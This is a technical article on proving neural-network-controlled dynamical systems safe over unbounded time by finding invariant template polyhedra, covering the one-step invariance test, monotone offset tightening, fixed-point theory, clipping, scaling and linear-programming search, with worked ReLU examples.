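# Finding invariant polyhedra for neural feedback loops by fixing facet directions and shrinking offsets

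## What does it take for a polyhedron to trap a system steered by a neural network?

A neural feedback loop is a dynamical system whose control input comes from a neural network. At each time step, the network receives the state of a machine, such as the position and speed of a car, and outputs a command. The machine responds, and the network receives its new state at the next step. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) uses this name. Other researchers write "neural network control system" or "neural feedback system", the term in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026).

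Anyone putting such a loop in a vehicle would want a proof that it never reaches certain bad states. One way to prove this is to find a region that contains every starting state and no bad state, then show that the loop's state cannot leave it. Polyhedra, which are sets with flat facets, suit this well because the proof requires one maximisation per facet.

### The loop, and why a proof over finitely many steps falls short

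Write x for the state, a vector of n real numbers, and x⁺ for the state one tick later. The loop is a rule

x⁺ = f(x, w),

where w is a disturbance (wind, friction, sensor error) that may take any value in a known bounded set W. The main case is a linear machine with a neural controller:

f(x, w) = Ax + Bπ(x) + w.

The matrix A describes how the machine moves on its own, B describes how the command acts on it, and π is the network. A ReLU network alternates affine maps with the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), applied to each entry separately. This makes π continuous and piecewise affine, meaning the state space splits into polyhedral pieces and π is affine on each one. The difficulty comes entirely from the number of pieces. Everett and colleagues assume that the noise has known bounds but an unknown distribution, so a proof has to hold for every w in W, however unlikely.

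Most verifiers for these loops work forward from the starting states. They compute a set that contains every state reachable after one step, then after two, and so on up to some horizon T. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents a recent verifier of this kind. It defines a system as safe when every trajectory reaches a goal set within T steps and none enters an unsafe state at any step up to T, with no requirement on later steps.

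A proof that covers only the first T steps can miss a later failure. Suppose a single number obeys x⁺ = x + w with |w| ≤ ½, starts between −1 and 1, and must stay below 4. After five steps it is at most 3½, so a proof with T = 5 succeeds, but at the sixth step it can reach 4. Raising T still leaves later steps unchecked if the system runs indefinitely. The computed sets are also usually larger than the true reachable sets, and the excess tends to build up from step to step. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems*, note that the guarantees of finite-time methods do not readily extend to infinite time.

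No trajectory that starts in an invariant set ever leaves it, under any allowed disturbance. If the set contains all the initial states and none of the bad ones, the loop is safe forever. Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021) introduced the first method for proving neural controllers safe over unbounded time in *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, and they require the set to be both safe and invariant. Either condition is easy to meet alone. The whole state space is invariant but contains the bad states, and the set of initial states avoids the bad ones but is rarely invariant.

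Checking invariance might seem to need infinitely many steps too, but one is enough. If every state in a set S has all its possible successors in S, then those successors have their own successors in S, and so on by induction. Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, rest their certificates for neural controllers on exactly this argument. They also deal with a gap that the discrete clock leaves open. Between ticks the machine keeps moving while the command stays constant, so a set that traps the sampled states need not contain the whole path. Their remedy is to enlarge the set by a bound on how far the state can stray between samples, and to require that the enlarged set avoid the bad states. (Methods that treat continuous time directly need a different test.)

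### Templates, offsets and the step map

A polyhedron is the set of points that satisfy finitely many inequalities c_i·x ≤ b_i. The vector c_i points straight out of the i-th facet, and the number b_i sets how far out that facet sits. Stack the m vectors as the rows of a matrix C, collect the numbers in a vector b, and the polyhedron is

P(b) = {x : Cx ≤ b}.

We now fix C and let only b vary. The fixed list of directions is the template, and the entries of b are the offsets. The idea comes from program analysis. In *Scalable Analysis of Linear Systems using Mathematical Programming*, Sankaranarayanan, Sipma and Manna fixed the coefficients of the inequalities in advance and left the constants free. They wanted a method between intervals, which are fast but crude, and general polyhedra, which require exponential computation in the worst case. Work on neural loops has since adopted the same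 terms, for instance in *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (2022), where the template may change from one time step to the next.

In the plane, the simplest bounded template has the four rows (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Every P(b) is then a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. The same construction gives boxes in higher dimensions. Adding the rows (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) gives the octagon template. Miné chose the name in *The Octagon Abstract Domain*, another work on program analysis, because these sets have at most eight edges in the plane. An octagon can cut the corners off a rectangle, which helps when two quantities may each be large but not both at once.

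Different offsets can describe the same set, because an offset can be slack. On the square where both coordinates lie between −1 and 1, for example, x₁ − x₂ never exceeds 2. Adding the inequality x₁ − x₂ ≤ 2 or x₁ − x₂ ≤ 3 therefore leaves the square unchanged, but only the first is tight, with its boundary touching the square at a corner. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues single out the tightest offsets for each set, those at which each inequality holds with equality somewhere in the set. When two sets are described this way, one lies inside the other exactly when each of its offsets is no larger than the other's corresponding offset.

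The tool for computing tight offsets is the support function. For a set S and a direction c, it is the largest value of c·x over x in S, which tells how far S extends in the direction c. Apply it to the set of all states that the loop can reach from P(b) in one step, once for each template row, and the result is the step map:

Φ_i(b) = max { c_i·f(x, w) : x in P(b), w in W }, for i = 1, …, m.

So Φ takes a vector of m offsets and returns another. The polyhedron P(Φ(b)) is the smallest one with the given template that contains every next state. When the disturbance simply adds on, as in the main case, its share separates out:

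Φ_i(b) = max { c_i·(Ax + Bπ(x)) : x in P(b) } + max { c_i·w : w in W }.

Everett and colleagues formulate exact one-step reachability for a neural loop as the same row-by-row maximisation, then relax it because the network makes it intractable in practice. They wanted to compute a chain of reachable sets over a finite horizon. The same maxima can be used to check invariance, because the input and output sets share a template and their offset vectors can be compared directly.

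**The test.** A non-empty polyhedron P(b) is invariant exactly when Φ(b) ≤ b in every entry.

If Φ(b) ≤ b, then for any x in P(b) and w in W, c_i·f(x, w) ≤ Φ_i(b) ≤ b_i for every i. The next state is therefore in P(b), and by induction so are all later states.

*If Φ_i(b) > b_i for some i*, then some x in P(b) and w in W give c_i·f(x, w) > b_i, so the trajectory from x under w leaves P(b) in one step.

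The argument does not depend on the form of f. Horváth, Song and Terlaky (2016), in *Invariance Conditions for Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, use the same equivalence for general nonlinear systems without neural networks: a polyhedron is invariant exactly when it lies inside the set of states whose successors satisfy its inequalities.

The form of f determines how hard the maximisations are. For a linear loop x⁺ = Ax, each one is a linear program, and duality combines all m of them into a single certificate. The polyhedron is invariant if and only if there is a matrix H with non-negative entries such that HC = CA and Hb ≤ b. Row i of H gives the weights that express c_iA as a non-negative combination of template rows, so c_i·Ax is bounded by the same combination of offsets. *A Novel Unified Approach to Invariance for a Dynamical System* (2014) traces this line of work to the control theorist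 Bitsoris, who studied polyhedra symmetric about the origin.

Horváth and colleagues extend the certificate to nonlinear f, but they assume, in effect, that each function c_i·f is concave. A box's facet directions come in opposite pairs, so each of these functions and its negative must both be concave. This is possible only if f is affine, which rules out a loop with a working ReLU. Without the assumption, their conditions remain correct, but checking them for a neural loop means solving non-convex problems, which they describe as significantly harder.

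### A loop with one ReLU, worked by hand

Consider a machine with two state variables:

x₁⁺ = ½x₁ + ½x₂
x₂⁺ = x₂ + π(x) + w, with |w| ≤ ½.

The second variable drifts with the disturbance, and the first follows it with a lag. The controller is a network with a single neuron,

π(x) = 1 − ReLU(½x₁ + 1½x₂).

It pushes x₂ up by 1 when the neuron is off and pulls x₂ down once ½x₁ + 1½x₂ is large enough. Suppose both variables start between −1 and 1, and the bad states are those with x₂ ≥ 4. The candidate trap is the square where both variables lie between −3 and 3. Its offsets in the box template are b = (3, 3, 3, 3), and the test needs four maximisations.

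| Facet direction | Quantity to maximise | A state that attains the maximum | Φ_i(b) | b_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | x₁⁺ | (3, 3) | 3 | 3 |
| (−1, 0) | −x₁⁺ | (−3, −3) | 3 | 3 |
| (0, 1) | x₂⁺ | (−3, 1), with w = ½ | 2½ | 3 |
| (0, −1) | −x₂⁺ | (−3, −3), with w = −½ | 2½ | 3 |

The first two rows follow directly because x₁⁺ does not depend on the network. For the third, x₂⁺ depends on whether the neuron is on. The neuron is off when x₂ ≤ −x₁/3, and then x₂⁺ = x₂ + 1 + w, which grows with x₂. When it is on, x₂⁺ = 1 − ½x₁ − ½x₂ + w, which falls as x₂ rises. For each x₁, the maximum is therefore at the switching point x₂ = −x₁/3. This maximum is largest at x₁ = −3, where x₂ = 1 and x₂⁺ reaches 1 + 1 + ½ = 2½. For the fourth row, −x₂⁺ is a convex function of the state, so its maximum over the square is at a corner. Checking all four corners gives a maximum of 2½.

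Every entry of Φ(b) is at most the matching entry of b, so the square is invariant. It contains the starting states and does not reach x₂ = 4, so the loop is safe for all time. Computing sets forward for any number of steps would not have shown this unless one of them happened to map into itself. The invariance depends on the network. With π set to zero, x₂⁺ = x₂ + w and the third entry of Φ(b) is b₃ + ½, which exceeds b₃, so no bounded box passes this test.

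Checking only the corners of the square would miss the worst state in the third row, (−3, 1), which lies partway along an edge, at the point where the neuron switches on. The largest value of x₂⁺ at the corners is only 1½. The switching line is easy to find with one neuron, but with a few hundred, the lines cut the box into so many pieces that the maximisation needs a solver.

A solver need not find the exact maximum, because any upper bound on Φ(b) that is at most b proves invariance. A bound that exceeds b does not disprove invariance, since the bound may be loose. In the example, maximising x₂, the command and the disturbance separately gives 3 + 1 + ½ = 4½, which fails the test. This bound is loose because the network never commands +1 when x₂ = 3. Everett and colleagues criticise earlier methods for neural loops for the same reason, because those methods allow both extremes of the control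 at every state.

### What the test leaves open

The test can only check a polyhedron that has already been chosen. The square of starting states, with half-width 1, would have failed, because from (−1, ⅓) the neuron is still off and x₂ can jump to about 1.83, which is outside the square. For a square of half-width r, the largest x₂⁺ is r/3 + 1½ and the other three maximisations always pass, so the square is invariant exactly when r ≥ 2¼. Avoiding the bad states requires r < 4, so any r with 2¼ ≤ r < 4 works, including the guess of 3. Guessing is impractical when m offsets can all vary separately and the network is too large to analyse by hand, so the first question is how to find an offset vector b that passes.

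The choice of C also limits which invariant sets can be found. Bacci and colleagues show this with a neural network that controls a car following another. The lead car travels at a constant 28 metres per second, the network speeds up or slows down the car behind, and a crash is a gap of zero. Their method starts from the initial states and adds template polyhedra to a union until the next one is already covered. They ran it on the same network with three templates. Rectangles produced sets so coarse that they included a crash. Octagons tracked the gap and avoided the crash, but they also tracked the cars' positions along the road, which increase forever, so the union never stopped growing. A template designed for the problem, which tracks the gap and ignores absolute position, produced a set that was both safe and invariant.

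Failure to find b can therefore mean that the loop is unsafe, or only that its invariant sets have the wrong shape for the template. Song and colleagues think the second case is common for boxes, because they consider a highly nonlinear loop unlikely to have a box-shaped invariant set.

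## Why does an invariant polyhedron stay invariant as its offsets are tightened?

An invariant polyhedron found by guessing is usually larger than it needs to be. In the one-neuron example, the square of half-width 3 proves that x₂ never reaches 4 but leaves open whether it can reach 2.9. A smaller invariant set could rule that out. If P(b) passes the test, the vector Φ(b) already computed for the test gives the offsets of another invariant polyhedron inside the first. Tightening means replacing b with Φ(b).

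### Monotonicity

Suppose a ≤ b in every entry. Lowering an offset can only remove points, so P(a) lies inside P(b). For each i, Φ_i(a) and Φ_i(b) are the maxima of the same quantity over P(a) and P(b), so Φ(a) ≤ Φ(b). This property, called monotonicity, holds for any network because the proof assumes nothing about f.

Now take a non-empty P(b₀) with Φ(b₀) ≤ b₀ and set b₁ = Φ(b₀). Then b₁ ≤ b₀, and applying Φ to both sides gives

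Φ(b₁) ≤ Φ(b₀) = b₁,

which is the invariance test for b₁. The same argument applies to b₂ = Φ(b₁) and to every later vector. The offsets therefore decrease, b₀ ≥ b₁ ≥ b₂ ≥ …, and every P(b_k) is invariant. None of these sets is empty, because each contains all successors of the states in the one before. It also follows that any trajectory starting in P(b₀) is inside P(b_k) from step k onwards.

In the one-neuron example, tightening the square of half-width 3 gives these boxes:

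| Step | Range of x₁ | Range of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 to 3 | −3 to 3 |
| 1 | −3 to 3 | −2.5 to 2.5 |
| 2 | −2.75 to 2.75 | −2.25 to 2.5 |
| 3 | −2.5 to 2.63 | −2.13 to 2.42 |
| Limit | −1.5 to 2 | −1.5 to 2 |

The smallest invariant square centred at the origin has half-width 2¼. Tightening moves the four offsets separately, so it ends with a smaller, off-centre box.

### The limit, and stopping before it

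If P(b₀) is bounded, the polyhedra P(b_k) are nested, closed, bounded and non-empty, so they share a point x, and the i-th offset never drops below c_i·x. The decreasing vectors b_k therefore converge to some b*. Since b* ≤ b_k, monotonicity gives Φ(b*) ≤ Φ(b_k) = b_{k+1} for every k. Taking the limit gives Φ(b*) ≤ b*, so P(b*) is also invariant. When f is continuous and W is closed, Φ(b*) = b*, so further tightening changes nothing. In that case b* is the largest fixed point of Φ below b₀, because if Φ(a) = a and a ≤ b₀, applying Φ repeatedly to both sides gives a ≤ b_k for every k, and hence a ≤ b*.

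How fast the offsets converge depends on the loop. For a linear machine with a ReLU controller, Φ is piecewise affine in b, so close to b*, halving the excess b − b* also halves the next excess. Once some number N of steps has halved every non-zero entry of the excess, each further N steps halve it again. In the table above, late steps each remove about 18 per cent of what remains. But N can be large. The loop x⁺ = 0.999x needs 693 steps to halve an interval around zero. Convergence can be even slower with smooth activation functions. For x⁺ = tanh(x), starting from [−1, 1], the half-width is about 0.12 after 100 steps and 0.06 after 400, so each halving requires roughly quadrupling the total number of steps.

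Slow convergence affects only precision, since every b_k has already passed the invariance test. Program analysts rely on the same fact. In abstract interpretation, a method that runs a program on sets of values (intervals, for instance) instead of single values, a loop invariant is a set that one pass through the loop maps into itself. Analysts tighten an invariant by applying the loop to it repeatedly, which produces a descending sequence. Halbwachs and Henry point out in *When the decreasing sequence fails?* that every term of this sequence is correct, so an analyser can stop after a fixed number of terms. A narrowing operator forces the sequence to end. According to *Decoupling the ascending and descending phases in Abstract Interpretation* (2022), several abstract domains (the families of sets that an analysis can work with) lack a proper narrowing operator because intersecting successive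 sets and stopping after k rounds is enough.

### Tightening with loose bounds

Exact values of Φ are expensive for a network of any size. Suppose a solver returns Φ̂(b) instead, with Φ̂(b) ≥ Φ(b) in every entry. If P(b) is invariant, take the entrywise minimum

b′ = min(b, Φ̂(b)).

Both b and Φ̂(b) are at least Φ(b), so b′ ≥ Φ(b). Since b′ ≤ b and Φ is monotone, Φ(b′) ≤ Φ(b) ≤ b′, so P(b′) is invariant. The argument uses monotonicity only for the exact map Φ, which does not have to be computed.

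This matters because practical bounds are often not monotone. Bound propagation, which pushes linear bounds through a network layer by layer, bounds each ReLU with straight lines. One common rule bounds ReLU(z) from below by the line 0 when the interval for z extends further on the negative side, and by the line z otherwise. On the interval [−1, 0.9], the rule gives the lower bound 0, which is exact. On the smaller interval [−0.8, 0.9], it switches to the line z and gives −0.8. Shrinking the input set can therefore loosen the bound, so without the minimum an offset could move back out.

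Harapanahalli and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the bounds are monotone. Their theorem, for neural loops in continuous time, starts from one invariant box and derives a nested family of boxes that converges to a box that attracts every trajectory starting in the first. Linear bounds on the network satisfy the assumption if they are computed once, over a region containing all the boxes. Taking the minimum of the old and new offsets makes the assumption unnecessary in discrete time. In *Localizing widening and narrowing*, Amato and Scozzari build the same safeguard into their program analyser, which intersects each descending result with the previous one.

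Loose bounds can still stop the tightening early. In the one-neuron example, separate maximisation, which was too loose to certify the square, gives bounds of 4½ and 8½ for the two facets of x₂ and 3 for the other two. Taking the minimum therefore leaves all four offsets at 3, and the square does not shrink. The rule must start from an invariant set, so at least one test has to succeed, perhaps with a slower and more exact solver, before faster-to-compute bounds can be used.

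### Invariant polyhedra can be intersected but not joined

Suppose P(a) and P(b) are both invariant, and let c = min(a, b), so that P(c) is their intersection. Then Φ(c) ≤ Φ(a) ≤ a and Φ(c) ≤ Φ(b) ≤ b. Hence Φ(c) ≤ c, and P(c) is invariant whenever it is non-empty. The same argument applies to the intersection of infinitely many invariant polyhedra.

The entrywise maximum has no such property. Consider the loop

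f(x₁, x₂) = (10·max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 3), 0),

which needs one ReLU. On the box [0, 2] × [0, 1] the sum x₁ + x₂ never exceeds 3, so every state moves to the origin and the box is invariant. The same holds for [0, 1] × [0, 2]. The maximum of their offsets gives [0, 2] × [0, 2], which contains the corner (2, 2), and that corner moves to (10, 0). The union of the two boxes is invariant, as any union of invariant sets is. The smallest box around the union adds a corner that belonged to neither.

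This asymmetry decides which "best" invariants exist. Let b_I be the tight offsets of the initial states. If any template polyhedron that contains the initial states is invariant, then intersecting all such polyhedra gives the least one. In the one-neuron example it is the limit found above. For a box from −l₁ to u₁ and from −l₂ to u₂ that contains the starting square, invariance requires

u₁ ≥ u₂, l₁ ≥ l₂, u₂ ≥ l₁/3 + 1½ and l₂ ≥ ½(u₁ + u₂) − ½.

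Together these force u₂ ≥ 2 and l₂ ≥ 1½, and the limit box attains both values.

A greatest invariant polyhedron inside a given safe set need not exist. Suppose the safe set in the ReLU loop just described is [0, 2] × [0, 2]. For u + v ≥ 3, the box [0, u] × [0, v] is invariant exactly when 9u + 10v ≤ 30, so [0, 2] × [0, 1.2] and [0, 10/9] × [0, 2] are both invariant. A greatest invariant box would have to contain both, which makes it the whole square, and the square is not invariant. Instead there are infinitely many invariant boxes, including these two, that cannot grow without leaving the safe set or losing invariance. Choosing among them as an operating region means deciding which variable should have more range.

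The general theory behind the least invariant is older than program analysis. Tarski (1955), in *A Lattice-Theoretical Fixpoint Theorem and Its Applications*, considered a complete lattice, an ordered collection in which every family has a greatest lower bound and a least upper bound. He proved that a monotone map from such a lattice to itself has a fixed point, and that its least fixed point is the greatest lower bound of all elements b that the map sends to something ≤ b. The offset vectors b ≥ b_I form a complete lattice if infinite entries are allowed. On it, define

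G(b) = max(b_I, Φ(b)).

The inequality G(b) ≤ b holds exactly when P(b) is invariant and contains the initial states, so the least fixed point of G is the least template invariant.

The theorem's other half, on the greatest fixed point, does not establish that a greatest invariant exists. Tarski's greatest fixed point is the least upper bound of the elements with Φ(b) ≥ b, whereas invariance requires Φ(b) ≤ b. The theorem also requires Φ to map the lattice into itself, and the set of offsets below those of a safe set does not meet this requirement when the safe set is not invariant.

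Cousot and Cousot (1979) showed in *Constructive Versions of Tarski's Fixed Point Theorems* that the least invariant above two others can be found by taking their maximum and then iterating upwards until the result is invariant. For the two boxes above, the width grows from 2 to 10, then to 90, and continues without bound. The least invariant box containing both is [0, ∞) × [0, 2], so no bounded invariant box contains them.

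### A loop with two separate families of invariant intervals

Tightening finds the largest fixed point below its start, which may be far above the least. One state variable is enough to show this. Let x⁺ = f(x) + w with |w| ≤ 0.25, where f is odd (f(−x) = −f(x)) and, for x ≥ 0,

f(x) = 0.5x + 1.5·max(0, x − 1) − 1.5·max(0, x − 2).

Without the controller, the machine's state halves at every step. The controller is a network of four ReLU neurons, and its output is zero while |x| ≤ 1. Beyond that, it pushes the state away from zero with a force that reaches 1.5 at |x| = 2 and stays constant for larger |x|.

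Since f is increasing, the largest next state from [−b, b] comes from x = b. By symmetry both offsets equal b and both entries of Φ are the same:

- Φ(b) = 0.5b + 0.25 for b ≤ 1
- Φ(b) = 2b − 1.25 for 1 ≤ b ≤ 2
- Φ(b) = 0.5b + 1.75 for b ≥ 2

The fixed points are 0.5, 1.25 and 3.5. The condition Φ(b) ≤ b holds for b between 0.5 and 1.25, fails between 1.25 and 3.5, and holds again from 3.5 upwards.

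Starting from b = 5, tightening gives 4.25, 3.875, 3.6875 and so on towards 3.5, with the excess over 3.5 halving each time. It never reaches the smaller family, and a better solver would not change this, because under a constant disturbance of 0.25 a state at 3.5 stays there forever. Starting from b = 1.2, the sequence is 1.15, 1.05, 0.85, 0.675, 0.5875 and on towards 0.5. The first steps are short because 1.2 is close to the fixed point at 1.25, where tightening leaves b unchanged. The distance from that point doubles at each step until b falls below 1.

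Suppose the loop starts in [−1, 1] and the bad states are those with |x| ≥ 2. The loop is safe because [−1, 1] is invariant and contains no bad states. Tightening from 5 would never show that the loop is safe.

### Keeping the initial states inside

Plain tightening can discard initial states. The set stays invariant, but it then bounds the state only from a later step. For example, if the loop starts in [−4, 4] and three tightening steps reduce the offset from 5 to 3.6875, the smaller interval bounds the state from step 3 onwards. The earlier intervals bound it before then.

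To get a single set that covers all times, no offset may fall below b_I. Each step becomes

b_{k+1} = max(b_I, Φ(b_k)),

which is the map G from above. If P(b_k) is invariant and b_k ≥ b_I, then b_{k+1} ≤ b_k, so Φ(b_{k+1}) ≤ Φ(b_k) ≤ b_{k+1} and invariance carries over. With loose bounds the rule is max(b_I, min(b_k, Φ̂(b_k))), and the same proof applies. In the example the offsets go from 5 to 4.25 to 4 and stay there.

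The same map can also be iterated upwards from b_I. Cousot and Cousot proved that this ascending iteration leads to the least invariant above its start. The general proof continues the iteration past its first limit, but the first limit is enough when f is continuous and the offsets stay bounded. Starting from the initial states avoids getting stuck at a large fixed point such as 3.5 when a smaller invariant exists. But the ascending terms don't establish invariance until the iteration stops growing. From [−1.3, 1.3], the half-widths grow to 1.35, 1.45, 1.65, 2.05, 2.775 and so on, approaching 3.5 without reaching it, and every interval along the way fails the invariance test. An interval with half-width 3.6, slightly above the limit, passes immediately.

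Program analysts therefore overshoot on purpose, using a widening operator that extrapolates from successive sets. In an example from *Automatic Modular Abstractions for Template Numerical Constraints* (Monniaux, 2010), the operator might extrapolate from [0, 1], [0, 2] and [0, 3] to [0, ∞). The descending sequence then recovers some of the lost precision. Halbwachs and Henry show that, for a counter that runs from 0 to 100, one descending step lowers the upper bound from infinity to 100.

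The recovery fails when widening overshoots to another fixed point. Monniaux gives the example of a program that counts up from 0 and resets on reaching 10. Widening from the start value 0 jumps to [0, ∞), which the loop maps onto itself, so descending doesn't shrink it. If the analysis starts from the larger set [0, 9], it finishes immediately with the right answer.

Tightening cannot shrink any invariant if the loop can always leave its state unchanged. Halbwachs and Henry consider a counter modulo 60 that advances only when an external signal arrives. Since the counter can stay the same on any pass, every set is contained in the set of its own successors. A neural feedback loop whose model allows the state to stay put for a tick would have the same problem, with Φ(b) ≥ b for every tight b. Halbwachs and Henry therefore restart the analysis from a well-chosen part of the result and intersect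 the new invariant with the old one. For template polyhedra, closure under the minimum justifies the intersection, provided both sets contain the initial states.

Gawlitza and Monniaux (2011), in *Improving Strategies via SMT Solving*, compute the least template invariant exactly, without widening, for programs built from linear arithmetic. A strategy picks one path through the code for each template row. Linear programming finds the offsets that the chosen paths produce, and a logic solver looks for a path that violates them. *Speeding Up Logico-Numerical Strategy Iteration (extended version)* (2014) explains that the search ends because there are finitely many strategies and the algorithm never picks the same one twice.

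A ReLU network is a program of this kind, since each neuron computes a linear formula and then tests its sign. The method therefore applies in principle to a linear machine with a ReLU controller and disturbances bounded by linear inequalities, though neither work tries it on one. The number of paths can double with every neuron, and Gawlitza and Monniaux report exponentially many improvement steps on contrived examples. They also prove that the underlying decision problem is complete for Π₂ᵖ, a class that contains both NP and co-NP and that most complexity theorists believe is strictly harder than either.

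## What can be done when the starting polyhedron is not invariant?

Tightening must start from an invariant polyhedron, and the safe region itself is usually not invariant, because some safe states are already moving outwards too fast for the controller to keep them inside. In the one-neuron example, suppose that both variables must stay between −2.1 and 2.1. From (−2.1, 0.7), where the neuron is about to switch on, x₂ can jump to 0.7 + 1 + ½ = 2.2, so this square is not invariant. It does contain an invariant box, in which both variables range from −1.5 to 2. The methods below look for such a box, and each ends by checking Φ(b) ≤ b or a bound that implies it.

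### Clipping proves nothing without a final test

If the starting polyhedron is not invariant, the tightening rule b ← min(b, Φ(b)) can stop at a polyhedron that is not invariant either. For example, take x⁺ = 2x on [−1, 1]. Both offsets are 1 and both entries of Φ(b) are 2, so the rule changes nothing and stops immediately, even though every state except 0 eventually leaves the interval. The rule stops once Φ(b) ≥ b, but invariance requires Φ(b) ≤ b. The proof that tightening preserves invariance does not apply here because it assumes Φ(b) ≤ b at the start.

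Clipping removes states that the loop cannot reach in one step from inside the set. It has no rule for removing states whose successors leave the set, which are the ones that need to be removed.

It can still work as a search if the test follows. Suppose a ≤ b and Φ(a) = a. Then a = Φ(a) ≤ Φ(b), so a ≤ min(b, Φ(b)), which means that clipping never cuts into a polyhedron whose offsets are a fixed point of Φ. Here is what it does to the square of half-width 2.1:

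| Clips | Range of x₁ | Range of x₂ | Largest next x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.1 to 2.1 | −2.1 to 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 1 | −2.1 to 2.1 | −1.6 to 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 2 | −1.85 to 2.1 | −1.6 to 2.1 | 2.117 |
| 3 | −1.725 to 2.1 | −1.6 to 2.1 | 2.075 |

The last box passes on all four facets, so it is invariant. Clipping succeeded partly by luck. Only states far to the left send x₂ above 2.1, and clipping removed most of them because the loop does not return there. Clipping fails in the one-dimensional loop with two families of invariant intervals. Starting from [−2, 2], it stops immediately because Φ(2) = 2.75, although [−1.2, 1.2] is invariant.

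### The exact recursion leaves the template

The correct way to remove bad states is to keep only those whose successors all stay inside. Start with S₀ = S and repeat

S_{k+1} = {x in S_k : f(x, w) in S_k for every w in W}.

Each step keeps every invariant subset of S, so if the recursion reaches a set that no longer changes, that set is the largest invariant subset of S. *Synthesizing Switching Controllers for Hybrid Systems by Continuous Invariant Generation* (Kapur, Zhan and Zhao, 2013) gives two reasons for avoiding this kind of recursion in hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete jumps. The backward sets are hard to compute for most continuous dynamics, and the recursion may never end even when they are easy to compute.

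Another obstacle is that new constraints may not fit the fixed template. For a linear loop x⁺ = Ax, the condition c_i·Ax ≤ b_i describes a half-space with normal c_iA, which is usually not a row of the template. Each step can therefore add as many new directions as the template has rows.

With a ReLU, the result need not be convex. In the square of half-width 2.1, the states that can leave in one step are those with x₂ > 0.6 and x₁ + x₂ < −1.2. They form a triangle against the left edge, with corners (−2.1, 0.6), (−2.1, 0.9) and (−1.8, 0.6). Removing it leaves a notch in the side of the square. The smallest box around the remaining set is the original square, which includes the removed states. A box inside the remaining set must also exclude some states that do not leave in one step, for instance by cutting everything with x₁ < −1.8 or everything with x₂ > 0.6, and the recursion does not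 determine which cut to make.

Some researchers keep the recursion but replace the single polyhedron. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (2026) uses grid cells, and *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* (2025) uses unions of boxes. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2022) instead runs the recursion outwards. It extracts the exact affine pieces of a ReLU network, starts from a small set already known to be invariant, and adds the states that lead into it. Every intermediate set is then invariant, so the computation can stop at any point. But it needs an initial invariant set, which is missing here.

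### Scaling the whole set

The simplest search within the template is to multiply all the offsets by a factor s between 0 and 1 and test whether the resulting polyhedron is invariant. If the starting polyhedron does not contain the origin, it should be scaled about a point inside it instead, preferably an equilibrium of the loop.

In the one-dimensional example, [−2, 2] fails the invariance test. Scaling it by 0.6 gives [−1.2, 1.2], which passes, since Φ(1.2) = 1.15. Scaling it by 0.2 gives [−0.4, 0.4], which fails, with Φ(0.4) = 0.45, because the disturbance stays at 0.25 however small the set is.

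For a linear loop x⁺ = Ax + w, this is the only way scaling can fail. Write φ_i for the largest value of c_i·Ax over P(b) and d_i for the largest value of c_i·w. The scaled set passes when s(b_i − φ_i) ≥ d_i for every i. If zero disturbance is allowed, each d_i is at least 0, so a set that passes at one scale passes at every larger one. With a neural controller, the scaled set can also fail at large scales, because the controller saturates or behaves badly far from where it was trained. The set may then pass only on an intermediate interval of scales, or on several intervals.

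Bisection can miss invariant scaled copies of the polyhedron because it shrinks the set after every failure, even when the set is already too small. Suppose the disturbance in the example can reach 0.4 and the safe region is [−3, 3]. Bisection tries half-widths 3, 1.5, 0.75, 0.375 and so on, which all fail, although every half-width from 0.8 to 1.1 passes. Trying s = 1, 0.9, 0.8 and so on finds the half-width 0.9 at s = 0.3. A sweep like this needs more tests than bisection, but it doesn't assume that every set that fails is too large.

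Scaling also keeps the proportions of the set fixed. For the one-neuron loop, a square centred at the origin must have a half-width of at least 2¼ to be invariant. Shrinking the square of half-width 2.1 therefore cannot make it invariant, even though clipping it produced an invariant box inside it.

### Moving single facets with linear-programming sensitivity

The offsets have to move separately. Ben Sassi and Girard (2010), in *Computation of Polytopic Invariants for Polynomial Dynamical Systems using Linear Programming*, show how to choose which ones to move and by how much for continuous-time systems ẋ = f(x), where f is a polynomial and there is no neural network. In continuous time, a polyhedron is invariant when the velocity on each facet points inwards or along the facet. The quantity to check on facet k is therefore the smallest inward speed, the minimum of −c_k·f(x) over that facet.

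This minimisation is not convex, so they compute a lower bound using blossoming, which replaces a variable of degree δ with δ copies of itself and makes the polynomial affine in each copy separately. Such a function attains its minimum over a box at a corner, so the dual problem becomes a linear program.

The search then goes as follows:

1. For each facet k, solve the linear program. This gives a lower bound d_k on the inward speed and a vector λ_k of multipliers, with one entry per template row.
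2. If every d_k is at least 0, stop, because P(b) is invariant.
3. Otherwise choose changes α to the offsets that maximise the smallest of the numbers d_k − λ_k·α. Each change is at most ε in size, and further limits on the offsets keep the polyhedron non-empty and inside a working box. This is one more linear program.
4. If that maximum is at least 0, P(b + α) is invariant. If it is negative, replace b by b + α, tighten any slack offsets, and go back to step 1.

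Step 4 can prove invariance without a new test because d_k − λ_k·α is a valid lower bound for the new polyhedron, however large α is, provided the new facets are non-empty. The old multipliers still satisfy the constraints of the dual problem after the offsets change, and the bound drops by exactly λ_k·α. Since α = 0 is an option, the worst bound cannot get worse from one round to the next, but it is not guaranteed to reach 0.

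Their first example is the FitzHugh–Nagumo model of a neuron, which has two state variables and a repeating cycle. With eight evenly spaced facet directions, the search found an invariant polygon around the cycle after 15 iterations. Each iteration solved eight linear programs with nine variables and 15 constraints, plus one more for the offsets. For a three-variable model of phytoplankton growth, the search took 11 iterations with 18 facets. All the computations ran in a few seconds.

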